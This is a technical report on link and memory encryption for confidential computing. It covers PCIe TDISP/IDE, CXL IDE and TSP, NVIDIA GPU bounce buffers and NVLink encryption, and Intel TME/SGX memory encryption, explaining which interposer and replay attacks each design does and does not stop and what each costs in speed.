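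Intel's code was further behind. Xu (2026), in *[PATCH v2 00/31] PCI/TSM*, proposed link encryption for TDX Connect in March and aimed for Linux 7.1, a target Xu called "quite aggressive". Gao (2026) records that the software device representing the TDX module in Linux entered a development branch only on 3 June. Arm could build on the shared Linux framework, but its own code was still to come.

The order of the phases affects security. After the first phase, an interposer on the link captures encrypted payloads, but the customer's virtual machine cannot check the device. After the third, the device could use private memory, but Linux would not yet offer the virtual machine a standard way to examine the device's certificates. A cautious customer would wait for the fourth phase or obtain the evidence another way.

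Devices were also late to support TDISP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) cites the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, under which Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still sent encrypted data through shared buffers. A customer who combined that driver with standard Linux 6.19 therefore had confidential GPU computing without TDISP's direct path to private memory.

### Relaying, reconfiguring and replacing the device

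TDISP does not reveal an interposer that relays every packet unchanged between the processor and a genuine GPU. The GPU's certificates are valid, its firmware is correct, and the interface report matches the real settings, so the virtual machine accepts the GPU. According to AMD's white paper, attackers on the link "will only see ciphertext". This is true of the payloads, but packet headers, sizes and timing can still leak information, as on any IDE link.

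TDISP does not require encryption for configuration requests, so an interposer could forge one that moves the GPU's registers to another address. If it does so before the lock, the wrong address appears in the interface report, and a virtual machine that checks the report can reject the device. If it does so after the lock, the GPU either refuses the change or enters the error state. The attacker can therefore interrupt the hospital's work but cannot redirect the patient records.

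This defence depends on the device maker, because the GPU has to recognise every setting that could weaken security, including those specific to that model. TDISP gives examples for the standard PCIe registers, but the manufacturer has to identify the rest. If the manufacturer misses a register, neither the link encryption nor the interface report will necessarily reveal the gap.

A substituted device without valid credentials fails earlier. An attacker can copy a real GPU's public certificates, but the fake device also needs the matching private key to sign the key exchange. If it uses its own key and certificate instead, the certificate chain won't lead to a manufacturer the virtual machine trusts. Swapping the GPU after the virtual machine has accepted it doesn't work either, because the replacement lacks the link keys and its first packet fails the tag check.

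The virtual machine has to enforce the rule. The host's security manager collects the evidence, but the customer's software decides whether to trust it. If that software accepts any certificate, a fake GPU gets the same access as a real one. If it rejects the fake but sends unencrypted data through a shared buffer, the attacker still gets the data.

### What acceptance proves

A careful check by the virtual machine establishes that the device holds a private key certified by its manufacturer, that it reported approved firmware, and that its settings were locked during the inspection. The check also establishes that the device shares link keys with the host's security manager.

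The firmware check can become outdated because some devices can install new firmware while running, unless the host uses TDISP to forbid updates when it locks the interface. A virtual machine on TDX Connect can request new measurements and include a random number in the request. The device signs the number along with its answer, so the hypervisor cannot pass off an old report as a new one.

A customer who accepts a single interface, such as one virtual slice of a GPU, must also trust the security manager of the whole device, because it separates that slice from everyone else's. Intel's guide requires a device to keep customer data in its attached memory confidential, but makes integrity protection for that memory optional.

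None of the evidence covers the board around the device. A genuine GPU can pass every check while someone taps the server's memory modules, the links to other GPUs or a management bus. The GPU's result may cross PCIe with full replay protection, but an interposer at a memory module could then replace it with an older value.

The link's security also depends partly on main memory. TDX Connect keeps the working data of the SPDM session, including its cryptographic state, in memory pages that the hypervisor sets aside for the TDX module. The keys for the PCIe link pass through that session, so an attacker who could break the encryption of those pages might not need to attack the link.

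## Does CXL link encryption protect memory attached over CXL?

CXL link encryption protects data traveling between the processor and a memory device, but it ends at the device's controller. The memory chips behind that controller sit on a second bus, where protection depends on what the processor or the device provides separately.

### Why servers attach memory over CXL

A processor has a fixed number of channels for memory modules. Once these are full, an operator can use CXL (Compute Express Link) to add more memory through PCIe connections. *IBEX* (2026), which proposes a compression scheme for such memory, lists the bandwidth of a 16-lane CXL connection as up to 128 GB per second, slightly more than two channels of DDR5 memory. The processor accesses the added memory with ordinary load and store instructions, in units as small as 64 bytes, rather than as a storage drive.

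CXL combines three protocols, described in *CXL-DMSim* (2024). CXL.io finds and configures devices, much as PCIe does. CXL.cache lets a device read the processor's memory and keep copies, and CXL.mem lets the processor use memory on the device. A GPU with its own memory can use all three, while a *memory expander*, which mainly supplies extra memory, needs only CXL.io and CXL.mem.

CXL.io uses PCIe IDE, so it presumably shares the flaws that PCI-SIG disclosed in 2025. CXL.cache and CXL.mem use a separate encryption scheme. Both schemes are optional and independent of each other, according to Makaram and Harriman's *Questions from the "Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption" Webinar*, so an operator who turns on encryption for CXL.io may still leave the memory traffic unencrypted.

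### How one tag covers several flits

CXL.cache and CXL.mem send their traffic in fixed-size units called *flits*. According to Synopsys' *Introduction to the Compute Express Link Standard*, the original flit is 528 bits long and consists of four 16-byte slots and a two-byte checksum. One flit can thus carry a 64-byte block of memory.

The encryption uses AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, as PCIe IDE does, but hides more. Makaram and Harriman's *Compute Express Link (CXL) Link-level Integrity and Data Encryption (CXL IDE)* (2021) specifies that only 32 bits of the flit header stay readable, and the authentication tag protects those too. The memory address is encrypted, so an interposer on the link cannot see which addresses the processor uses. It can still measure the amount and timing of the traffic. Control flits, which handle tasks such as resending damaged data, are not encrypted.

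An authentication tag is 96 bits and fills one slot, so giving every flit its own tag would use up a quarter of the slots. CXL instead computes one tag over a run of consecutive flits, called a *MAC epoch*, and sends it in a later flit. Each end keeps a 64-bit counter that increases by one with every tag and is never sent over the link. Flits arrive in the order they were sent, so CXL does not need the three sub-streams that PCIe uses.

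The flits in one epoch share a tag but may be going to different devices, so a switch cannot forward the epoch intact. It has to decrypt the flits, sort them and encrypt them again with the keys for the next link. CXL.cache and CXL.mem therefore have no equivalent of PCIe's selective streams, and a compromised switch can read any memory traffic that only the link encryption protects.

### Containment mode and skid mode

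In *containment mode*, one tag covers five flits, and the receiver holds their contents until it has checked the tag, so altered data goes no further. This delays every transfer, and the tags take up one slot in 20.

In *skid mode*, one tag covers 128 flits, so tags take only one slot in 512. The receiver decrypts each flit and releases it immediately, which adds almost no delay, but the processor may use altered data before the check fails.

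Suppose an interposer alters the first flit of an epoch. The receiver can release the whole epoch before it sees the tag:

128 flits × 64 bytes = 8,192 bytes

The tag may also arrive as late as the sixth flit after the epoch ends, which adds at most 6 × 64 = 384 bytes. The upper limit is therefore 8,576 bytes, or about 8.4 KB. The actual amount of data is a little lower because some slots hold requests or tags instead.

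A busy 16-lane link at PCIe 5.0 speed carries this amount in about 0.14 microseconds, long enough for a processor core to execute several hundred instructions. The rule limits the number of flits but not the time, so an interposer that stalled the link just before the tag might gain longer, until one end timed out.

An attacker who knew that a flit contained an account balance of 50 could change it to 900 by flipping bits of the ciphertext. In skid mode, a bank's program might then approve a payment before the tag check failed. The attacker would first have to find the right flit, which is difficult when the addresses are encrypted. Replaying an old flit would not work even in skid mode, because the receiver would decrypt it with the current counter value and get meaningless data.

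After a failed check, the receiver drops all further protected traffic until the link resets, and both ends must then set up new keys. An attacker would get one attempt per reset, but the reset would not reverse a payment already sent. Makaram and Harriman concede that skid mode adds a security risk, which designers have to weigh against its speed. Containment is the safer choice where interposers are a concern.

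Newer versions of CXL also have a 256-byte flit with 15 slots. In containment mode, one tag covers two of these flits. The receiver holds unchecked flits in a buffer, and too many error notices in a row could overflow it and leave the receiver with incomplete data. A March 2025 change to the specification, CXL Consortium's *Max Inband Error.Poison flits between two protocol flits* (2025), sets a minimum size for the buffer and requires the receiver to treat the link as insecure if the buffer overflows.

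### What the TEE Security Protocol asks of a memory device

In November 2023, CXL 3.1 introduced the TEE Security Protocol (TSP) to control who may read the memory inside the device, which link encryption does not do. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1* (Das Sharma and Wagh, 2023) describes TSP as a way to bring directly attached memory devices inside the trust boundary of a confidential virtual machine. TSP uses ideas similar to TDISP's.

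Under TSP, the host authenticates the memory device through SPDM and locks its configuration. The device also tracks a *TE state*, which marks whether memory belongs to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and can do so for each 64-byte block. CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024) defines a version for devices that manage their own cache coherency. In that version, each read request shows whether it is made on behalf of a TEE. If a non-TEE read reaches a TEE block, the type of the device's reply reveals the mismatch.

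*Increasing AI and HPC Application Performance with CXL Fabrics* (Bowman, Scargall and Dattaprasad, 2024) lists encryption of sensitive data in both host and device memory as a key capability of TSP. But TSP does not specify how the host or device implements its security, so two devices could both support it and still offer different protection against an interposer at their memory chips.

TSP also assumes that the device is attached directly to the host. Several hosts may divide up the memory of one device, but TSP does not cover memory that they use simultaneously, or devices behind a CXL switch. The CXL Consortium expects that the processor may have to encrypt the data itself for memory reached through switches, and leaves this to a future version.

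### The second bus inside a memory expander

A memory expander contains a controller and ordinary memory chips, often connected by the same kind of DDR bus that links a processor to its main memory. *ShieldCXL* (Choi, Kim et al., 2025) counts both this bus and the wiring on the memory modules as places to attack. The controller has to decrypt data that arrives over CXL before storing it, so the link's counters and tags do not extend to the chips.

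Suppose the bank's program keeps the customer's balance in a memory expander, and a withdrawal reduces it from 900 to 50.

An interposer on the CXL link has recorded the encrypted flits that carried the 900. When the program next reads the balance, the interposer resends those flits. The processor's counter has advanced since the recording, so the tag check fails and, in containment mode, the program receives no data.

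Now move the interposer to the wires between the expander's controller and its memory:

1. The interposer records the stored block that contains 900.
2. The program writes 50, which crosses the CXL link safely and reaches the controller.
3. When the program reads the balance, the interposer returns the recorded block.
4. The controller sends 900 to the processor, encrypted with the current counter value and covered by a valid tag.
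5. The processor checks the tag and accepts 900.

The link encryption has worked exactly as designed. Its tag proves that the controller sent 900, but the controller had no way to know that the value was out of date. What the second interposer can achieve depends on how the processor or the device protects the stored data:

| Protection of the stored data | What an interposer at the memory chips can still do |
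|---|---|
| None | Read, alter and replay it |
| Encryption | Replay it, or alter it with unpredictable results |
| Encryption and a tag for each block | Replay an old block together with its old tag |
| Encryption, tags and freshness | Observe access patterns or interrupt service |

*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a way to protect the DDR interface of ordinary memory against such replay.

### Whether the processor or the device should encrypt

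The processor can encrypt data before it leaves the chip. AMD demonstrated this with its SEV technology, running confidential containers (isolated software packages) across DDR and CXL memory. In the CXL Consortium's *Questions from "A Look into the CXL Device Ecosystem and the Evolution of CXL Use Cases" Webinar*, AMD says the method works with any CXL memory expander and protects data in transit and in storage.

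AMD's memory encryption keeps the content secret from switches and from the expander's own controller, which CXL link encryption cannot do. However, it lacks freshness, so an operator who used it without link encryption would leave both the CXL link and the memory chips open to replay. Adding link encryption protects the link from replay, but the bus between the expander's controller and its memory chips remains exposed.

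Encryption at the processor also limits what an expander can do. Encrypted data looks random and barely compresses, so an expander that compresses data, like the one in *IBEX*, would lose most of its benefit. A device that computes on the data it stores also needs to be able to read that data. Both kinds of device have to receive data they can read from the link and encrypt it themselves before storing it.

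The patent *Memory encryption engine interface in compute express link (CXL) attached memory controllers* describes devices of this kind, which may encrypt their memory and may also check its integrity and track who owns it. Without freshness protection, a device that does all three would still accept the replay in the bank example.

Another approach is to make the second bus harder to reach. Choi and colleagues base their design on sealed CXL memory. A seal protects the wires behind it only as long as opening it always destroys the device or triggers an alarm. They also study how to hide which memory device a request is going to when a switch connects several hosts and devices, since encrypting the content leaves such access patterns visible.

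### Products, research and the lack of published attacks

By February 2026, the consortium was offering version 4.0 of the specification, but buyers can learn little about a product's security from its version number. The consortium's *"An Overview of the CXL 3.X Specification" Webinar Q&A Recap* explains that people usually call something a "CXL 3.0 device" because of its speed, and that software can use individual features regardless of the version. A buyer therefore has to ask separately about link encryption, containment mode and TSP, and about encryption, integrity and freshness in the device's own memory.

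*Enhancing Security in CXL* (Arora, 2025), a talk from the design software company Siemens EDA, presents protocol tests that chip designers can use, covering invalid keys, resent traffic and changes to the TE state. Passing them would show that a device follows the rules for the link and for access control, but not that it can detect stale data from its memory chips.

Other research concerns different attackers. *Space-Control* (2026) addresses isolation between processes that share CXL memory. In *Analyzing the Security Implications of the CXL.cache Protocol*, Doerfling used an Intel-based accelerator to show that a CXL device can time its own requests to tell whether and where the processor has cached a line of memory. Link encryption would not prevent this, because the device is a legitimate endpoint with its own keys. Doerfling considers the shared-hardware scenario unrealistic, since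 an attacker with full access to physical memory could read the data directly.

No one appears to have published an interposer attack on an encrypted CXL link or on the memory bus inside an expander. The lack of published attacks on the link is consistent with its design, at least in containment mode. But it is weak evidence that the memory bus inside the expander is safe, because the DDRop interposer already drops writes to DDR5 modules in ordinary servers, and some expanders could use the same modules. An attacker would still have to adapt the method to the expander's controller, and soldered memory chips would be harder to reach than modules in sockets.

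## Are the links and memory of AI accelerators encrypted?

On a server with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, a model's weights can stay encrypted in main memory, on the PCIe link to a GPU and on the NVLink connections between GPUs. They are generally unencrypted inside the GPU package. On the previous generation, Hopper, they also cross NVLink unencrypted when one confidential virtual machine uses all eight GPUs.

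Suppose a confidential virtual machine holds a 70-billion-parameter model in main memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB, and the virtual machine must transfer them to the GPUs.

| Where the weights are | Hopper, eight GPUs | Blackwell B200, up to eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Encrypted by the processor | Encrypted by the processor |
| PCIe link to the GPU | AES-GCM with tags and counters | AES-GCM with tags and counters |
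| The GPU's own memory | Unencrypted | No documented encryption |
| NVLink to another GPU | Unencrypted | Encrypted, with few published details |

### Bounce buffers between processor and GPU

Without TDISP, a GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. NVIDIA's driver gets around this with a *bounce buffer*, an area of main memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. Whoever controls the host can read everything in it, so the driver puts only ciphertext there. The weights take this route:

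1. The driver, running inside the virtual machine, reads a piece of the weights from private memory.
2. It encrypts the piece with AES-GCM and writes the ciphertext and its tag into the bounce buffer.
3. A copy engine in the GPU fetches them over PCIe.
4. The GPU checks the tag, decrypts the piece and stores it in a protected region of its own memory.

Results come back the same way in reverse. The key is the one that the driver and the GPU agreed at startup.

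On the PCIe link, this encryption stops an interposer from reading, altering or replaying the weights, much as IDE does. The flaws that PCI-SIG disclosed in IDE should not help the attacker, because this encryption does not rely on PCIe to keep data in order. The PCIe packets that carry the ciphertext are not themselves protected, so an interposer can still see their addresses and sizes.

The tag stays with the ciphertext in main memory too, so an interposer at a memory module cannot pass off an old piece in the bounce buffer as a new one. The original weights, which sit in private memory under the processor's own encryption, are a better target. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) gives example settings for Intel servers that turn memory encryption on and the "Memory Integrity" option off. A customer who copied these settings would have encrypted weights in main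 memory with no cryptographic tag to expose tampering.

The driver and the GPU should also change their key before they run out of the one-time numbers that AES-GCM needs. NVIDIA (2025) listed no support for this on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-GPU mode in the release notes for its 580 driver. If the numbers run out in that Hopper mode, transfers fail and the application crashes. NVIDIA advised restarting the virtual machine, which creates new keys.

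Encrypting in software is slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 GB per second from the processor to one GPU, with one processor core doing the encryption. More threads did not help, and 16 of them cut the speed to 5.4 GB per second. Without confidential computing, the same path carried 51.6 GB per second. Loading 140 GB into one GPU would take about 14 seconds instead of 3. (A separate comparison in the paper puts the encrypted path at only 3.5 GB per second, which would make it 40 seconds.)

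Each GPU has its own encrypted session, so a server can load weights onto several GPUs at once. Newer versions of the OpenSSL library also speed up encryption, and NVIDIA expects systems with bounce buffers to benefit most. The weights normally stay in the GPU once loaded, so the slowdown occurs mainly at startup.

### Direct access through TDISP and IDE

Once the virtual machine has accepted the GPU, TDISP and IDE let the GPU read the weights directly from private memory. Hardware in the two PCIe ports encrypts the link, so the speed of a single CPU core no longer limits the transfer.

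With a bounce buffer, the encryption extends from the driver inside the virtual machine into the GPU, but it covers only the data that the driver encrypts. IDE covers every packet on its stream, including commands to the GPU's registers, but only between the two ports.

Hopper has only the bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Blackwell can use direct access instead, given a compatible processor and supported firmware and drivers. The Blackwell server that Asad and Grunseid tested was still using bounce buffers in June 2026, and they wrote that the hardware and driver support needed for direct access was not yet shipping for their setup. Customers on that setup therefore relied on software to protect PCIe traffic.

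### NVLink on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

An H100, a Hopper GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so a 140 GB model needs at least two. The GPUs exchange partial results over NVLink throughout the computation and can also use it to copy weights to each other.

Hopper's single-GPU mode does not allow GPUs to communicate with each other, so it has no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. A customer who needs more than one GPU must use Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four NVLink switch chips in a server to one confidential virtual machine. Data between the processor and the GPUs still goes through encrypted bounce buffers, but NVIDIA left data between the GPUs unencrypted to improve performance.

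The missing encryption exposes the data to hardware on the wires, though not to another customer's software, since no other customer shares those GPUs or switches. An interposer between a GPU and a switch chip could read weights and partial results, and an active one could change them, with no authentication tag to reveal the change. Attestation would not reveal the interposer either.

Blackwell adds NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* attributes the change to cryptographic hardware in NVLink that works at or near the speed of the link. NVIDIA also sells Blackwell in racks that connect 72 GPUs, well above the limit of eight.

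NVIDIA's next platform, Rubin, is meant to remove that limit. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain across 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. VentureBeat reported from the announcement at the 2026 CES trade show that the rack encrypts every bus. A rack has many more connectors and cables between GPUs than a single board, so encrypting them would protect more places where an interposer could sit.

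In ordinary AI clusters, a network card can read GPU memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential computing modes block this. According to Asad and Grunseid, weights sent to another server instead go from the GPU through the processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to its GPU. Each transfer between a processor and a GPU again uses bounce buffers, so the weights pass through the main memory of both servers, where an interposer may be easier to install than at a GPU.

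### What NVIDIA discloses about NVLink encryption

NVIDIA has published the cipher, key length and nonce length (the nonce is a number that changes with each message) for the channel between driver and GPU, along with how each end counts messages to detect replays. It has published much less about NVLink encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU uses 256-bit AES-GCM on all paths in and out, but also that Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode, so their general statement doesn't establish which cipher Blackwell uses on NVLink. They leave the details of encryption and authentication algorithms outside their paper's scope.

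An active interposer could alter a model's partial results if the link encryption lacks tags, and could replay results from an earlier request if it lacks counters. Blackwell may well prevent both attacks, since counters add little overhead on a link. But NVIDIA's white paper does not document these protections for NVLink, and a customer cannot check for them from inside a virtual machine.

Performance measurements are weak evidence that NVLink encryption adds tags to the data. Bulk copies between Blackwell GPUs lose 11 to 12% of their bandwidth when the encryption is on, and a 16-byte tag for every 128 bytes of data would take up 11% of the link. Encryption hardware that runs slightly slower than the link could also explain the loss, in which case the loss would not be evidence either way about tags.

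### From announcement to released driver

NVIDIA's documents do not always distinguish what the chips can do from what customers can use. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described Blackwell's encrypted NVLink in the present tense. According to release notes from the same month, the 580 driver limited each confidential virtual machine on Blackwell to one GPU. A forum user who tried eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear, and learned from a reply that support would come in a later release. A user afterwards confirmed that eight B200s worked with the 590 driver and full NVLink encryption.

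| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Generally available in early 2024, with CUDA 12.4 (NVIDIA's GPU programming software) |
| Hopper, eight GPUs, NVLink unencrypted | Generally available in early 2025, with driver 570 |
| Blackwell B200, one GPU | Generally available in August 2025, with driver 580 |
| Blackwell B200, up to eight GPUs, NVLink encrypted | Working with driver 590, and in the deployment guide by April 2026 |
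| Blackwell, direct access through TDISP and IDE | Not yet shipping for the June 2026 benchmark, which used driver 595 |
| Rubin, whole rack | Announced in January 2026, absent from the April 2026 deployment guide |

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers confidential containers, also lists the newer HGX B300 server board for use with one or several GPUs. Nertney's April 2026 guide covers only Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, in servers with Intel or AMD processors. An operator buying Rubin for its rack-wide encryption would need to ask which driver turns it on.

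NVIDIA has since added a mode for customers who do not want a virtual machine. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that the company introduced Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026 for developers of frontier models who rent dedicated servers from cloud providers. The customer controls the host and all its software, with no hypervisor from the provider. NVIDIA's trust boundary includes the customer's administrators but excludes the owner of the infrastructure. The provider's technicians can still reach the machine, so protection against an interposer depends on the same link and memory encryption as before.

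### Why the memory inside the GPU package is unencrypted

GPUs such as the H100 and B200 keep their working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor die in the same package. The H100 protects this memory with access rules. It sets aside a protected region, and users' programs can move data out of that region only through the copy engines, which encrypt whatever they write outside it.

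The RTX PRO 6000 is a Blackwell GPU that uses ordinary graphics memory, with the memory chips on the circuit board outside the GPU package. NVIDIA's 580 release notes state that the GPU encrypts traffic to and from those chips, but they make no such statement about the B200. NVIDIA appears to encrypt memory traffic only where it leaves the package, on wires that an attacker could reach on the board.

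Tapping the wires to HBM would be much harder than tapping a memory module. HBM has no socket, and each stack has 1,024 or more data wires, all far thinner than a hair, that run a few millimetres through a layer of silicon under the chips. An attacker would need a semiconductor laboratory to open the package without damaging it, make contact with enough of those wires and record several billion bits per second from each, while keeping the GPU cooled and running.

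Encrypting HBM would also be demanding because of its speed. A B200 moves data to and from HBM at about 8 TB per second, more than four times the speed of its NVLink connections. Adding freshness would bring the same record-keeping overhead as in main memory.

The location of the wires protects HBM only against attacks on those wires. A flaw in the GPU's firmware or access rules could still expose the weights unencrypted. Customers may also read that GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say so in their introduction, but they measured speed and did not examine any security property.

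### Grace and Vera processors

NVIDIA makes its own processors, Grace and its successor Vera, for some servers. Vera's memory modules are replaceable, so an attacker could insert an interposer, as in an Intel or AMD server.

If Rubin encrypts every bus, as VentureBeat reported, that should include the one between Vera and its memory. But encryption alone would not stop an interposer on that bus from altering or replaying the weights. That description doesn't specify whether Vera adds tags, counters or both, which matters more for weights in main memory than the size of the security domain.

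There is even less evidence about Grace. Nertney's guide requires an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV-SNP, which excludes Grace systems. NVIDIA's newer documentation extends confidential computing to "NVIDIA CPUs" in general, but that wording does not establish whether Grace encrypts its memory or how either processor would detect tampering.

### Accelerators from other companies

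AMD's SEV-TIO is a feature of its CPUs, so it does not show that AMD's Instinct accelerators support TDISP or encrypt the links between them. An operator would need to confirm both before treating a server of AMD chips as equivalent to one with Blackwell GPUs.

*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post by elsiejang1, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when it was written. It adds that leading AI companies spread their models over several kinds of chip. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips and Google's TPUs as well as NVIDIA GPUs, and OpenAI has made deals with Broadcom and AMD. Copies of one model may therefore run on hardware with very different protection, and an attacker can choose the weakest. Encrypting NVLink in one data center does little to protect a model's weights if the same weights cross unencrypted wires in another.

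### What encryption costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, compared protected and unprotected runs on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. Each pair used the same GPUs and disks. The protected runs had the GPUs in confidential mode and the software in a TDX virtual machine. They rebooted the server between tests because leftover state from an earlier run had once made a 2% loss look like 16%.

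Ordinary computation inside the GPU hardly slowed down, but sending data or commands across an encrypted boundary took longer. Sending one command to the GPU through an encrypted channel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. A language model that issues 181 commands for each step of its output incurs this delay 181 times per step. In a synthetic test of this kind, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as one command, the slowdown shrank to 4%.

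The choice of software made a similar difference with real models. In confidential mode on one GPU, an unmodified version of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, lost 34 to 39% of its throughput. Normally the GPU starts on the next token (a word or part of a word) while the last one is still on its way to the processor, but in confidential mode the program waited for each transfer to finish. After the researchers moved the transfers to a separate thread and applied other patches, the loss for a different model was under 1% in most tests, though it was 6.5% for one combination of long inputs and outputs.

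Software cannot remove the cost of encrypting NVLink. The paper gives these results for four B200s:

| Communication between GPUs | Unprotected | Encrypted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk reads by the copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Reads by the compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce (every GPU receives the combined result) | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
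| All-to-all (every GPU sends data to every other) | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | About 4 times as long |

The read figures appear to be totals across all GPU pairs. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for all-reduce and all-to-all, but the losses shown here, calculated from their throughput figures, are larger.

The slowdown a user notices depends on how much the GPUs have to communicate. The main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, and requests with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Median throughput over five runs fell by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. An operator could therefore halve the percentage loss by using four GPUs, which still generated 94% as many tokens per second as eight. With only 256 tokens of output, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because reading the prompt involves heavy traffic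 between GPUs and takes up a larger share of the time when the answer is short.

Training requires much more communication. With encryption, it took 11 to 13% longer in two of the three setups tested and 24% longer in the third, which used 8-bit numbers. Computation is faster with 8-bit numbers, so encrypted communication takes up a larger share of each step.

NVIDIA's own results for running models are similar. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, based on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters on an HGX B300. Across 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%. Only two combinations kept at least 98%. NVIDIA used patched software, so an operator with a standard installation should not expect these numbers.

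The two accounts differ on what causes the slowdown. NVIDIA attributes it to command submission and the narrower path between processor and GPU, and doesn't list NVLink as a cause. Asad and Grunseid found that NVLink is the main remaining cause once the software is patched. NVIDIA tested only running a finished model, where NVLink's effect is smallest. A company that plans to train on encrypted GPUs should expect a slowdown closer to that in the independent training tests.

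## What does server memory encryption guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A thief who removes a memory module from a modern Intel or AMD server with memory encryption enabled gets ciphertext without the key. An attacker who leaves an interposer on the memory bus can learn more, because repeated values produce repeated ciphertexts. The attacker can also replace current data with an older copy, and neither company documents a current server design that would detect this. The designs differ mainly in how they stop a malicious hypervisor and whether they detect altered data.

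### AES-XTS on one memory line

A processor exchanges data with main memory in lines of 64 bytes. The AES cipher works on 16 bytes at a time, so the memory controller splits each line into four blocks and encrypts them separately. Most servers use a mode called AES-XTS, which mixes the address into the encryption through a mask called the *tweak*. For block j (0 to 3) of the line at address A:

Tⱼ = E(K₂, A) × αʲ

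Cⱼ = E(K₁, Pⱼ ⊕ Tⱼ) ⊕ Tⱼ

E is AES, P is the content, C is the ciphertext, and K₁ and K₂ are two secret keys. Multiplying by the fixed factor αʲ gives each of the four blocks its own mask T. The controller combines the mask with the content before encrypting it and with the result afterwards. To decrypt, it recomputes the mask from the address and reverses the steps. The ciphertext is the same length as the content, so the controller stores and fetches nothing extra.

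A toy version with 4-bit blocks shows the effect. Let the cipher turn x into 7x + 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Suppose address 100 gives the mask 5 and address 101 gives the mask 12. To store a 9 at address 100, the controller takes these steps:

1. It combines the value with the mask: 9 ⊕ 5 = 12 (in binary, 1001 ⊕ 0101 = 1100).
2. It encrypts the result: 7 × 12 + 3 = 87, which leaves a remainder of 7.
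3. It combines this with the mask again: 7 ⊕ 5 = 2.

The program later overwrites the 9 with a 3, and then writes 9 again. A second program does the same at address 101.

| Value written | Ciphertext at address 100 | Ciphertext at address 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 10 |

Someone watching address 100 sees 2, 8, 2 and can tell that the first value has come back, but not what it is. Comparing the two addresses doesn't reveal that both programs stored the same numbers. An attacker also can't move a value by copying its ciphertext. If they copy the 2 from address 100 to address 101, the controller removes the mask for address 101 and gets 1 instead of 9.

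In a technical paper on memory protection, Intel (2026) calls this kind of encryption a "codebook", with a separate one for every 16-byte block. If a program changes only a balance in the first block of a 64-byte line, the ciphertexts of the other three blocks stay the same, so an observer can also tell which quarter of the line changed.

Software can hide repeated values in encrypted memory by storing a random number beside each value, such as an account balance. Intel warns that choosing the random number only once merely enlarges the attacker's codebook, the table that matches ciphertexts to values. The program must therefore generate a new random number for every write. Adding an 8-byte random number to an 8-byte balance also doubles the space it takes up.

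An attacker who alters the ciphertext has less control over the decrypted data with AES-XTS than with the counter mode used on PCIe links. Flipping one bit makes the whole 16-byte block decrypt to unpredictable data, but AES-XTS itself has no authentication tag for detecting the change.

### TME and TME-MK

Intel's basic design, Total Memory Encryption (TME), uses one AES-XTS key for all of a processor's memory. The chip derives the key from a secret fixed at manufacture and a value that can change at each boot. Data in the processor's caches stays unencrypted, and the memory controller decrypts any data that software reads. TME therefore protects the data on a stolen memory module but not against a hypervisor, which reads memory through the same controller as other software.

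The multi-key version, TME-MK, can encrypt each page of memory with a different key. Software selects a key by putting its number, the *KeyID*, in the upper bits of the physical address. Intel's (2026) memory encryption specification allows up to 32,767 keys besides the default one, though a given processor may support fewer. The KeyID never leaves the chip and isn't part of the tweak, so two virtual machines' ciphertexts differ because of their keys, not their KeyIDs.

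TME-MK alone does not protect memory from the hypervisor, which can use any KeyID with any page. For example, the hypervisor could read the bank's balance by mapping the page with the bank's KeyID. SGX on servers and TDX both use the TME-MK hardware, but they restrict which software may use each key.

Encryption may not cover all of a server's memory. Intel warns in its specification that the processor's list of encryption features may not describe memory behind external controllers, such as CXL devices. The firmware marks each memory range that the processor can encrypt, and system software has to check those marks before relying on TME-MK.

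### From client SGX to server SGX

Intel's older desktop and laptop processors had the replay protection that its server processors now lack. SGX isolates part of a program, called an *enclave*, instead of a whole virtual machine. On those older processors, SGX's memory encryption engine used an integrity tree with its topmost counters stored on the chip, so an interposer could not return old enclave data undetected.

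The difficulty was the limit on enclave memory, which was 256 MB before the third generation of Xeon Scalable server processors, according to an Intel support page. From that generation on, the limit was 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB in a two-processor server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues give the older limit as 512 MB in their 2026 poster on the TEE.fail attack.

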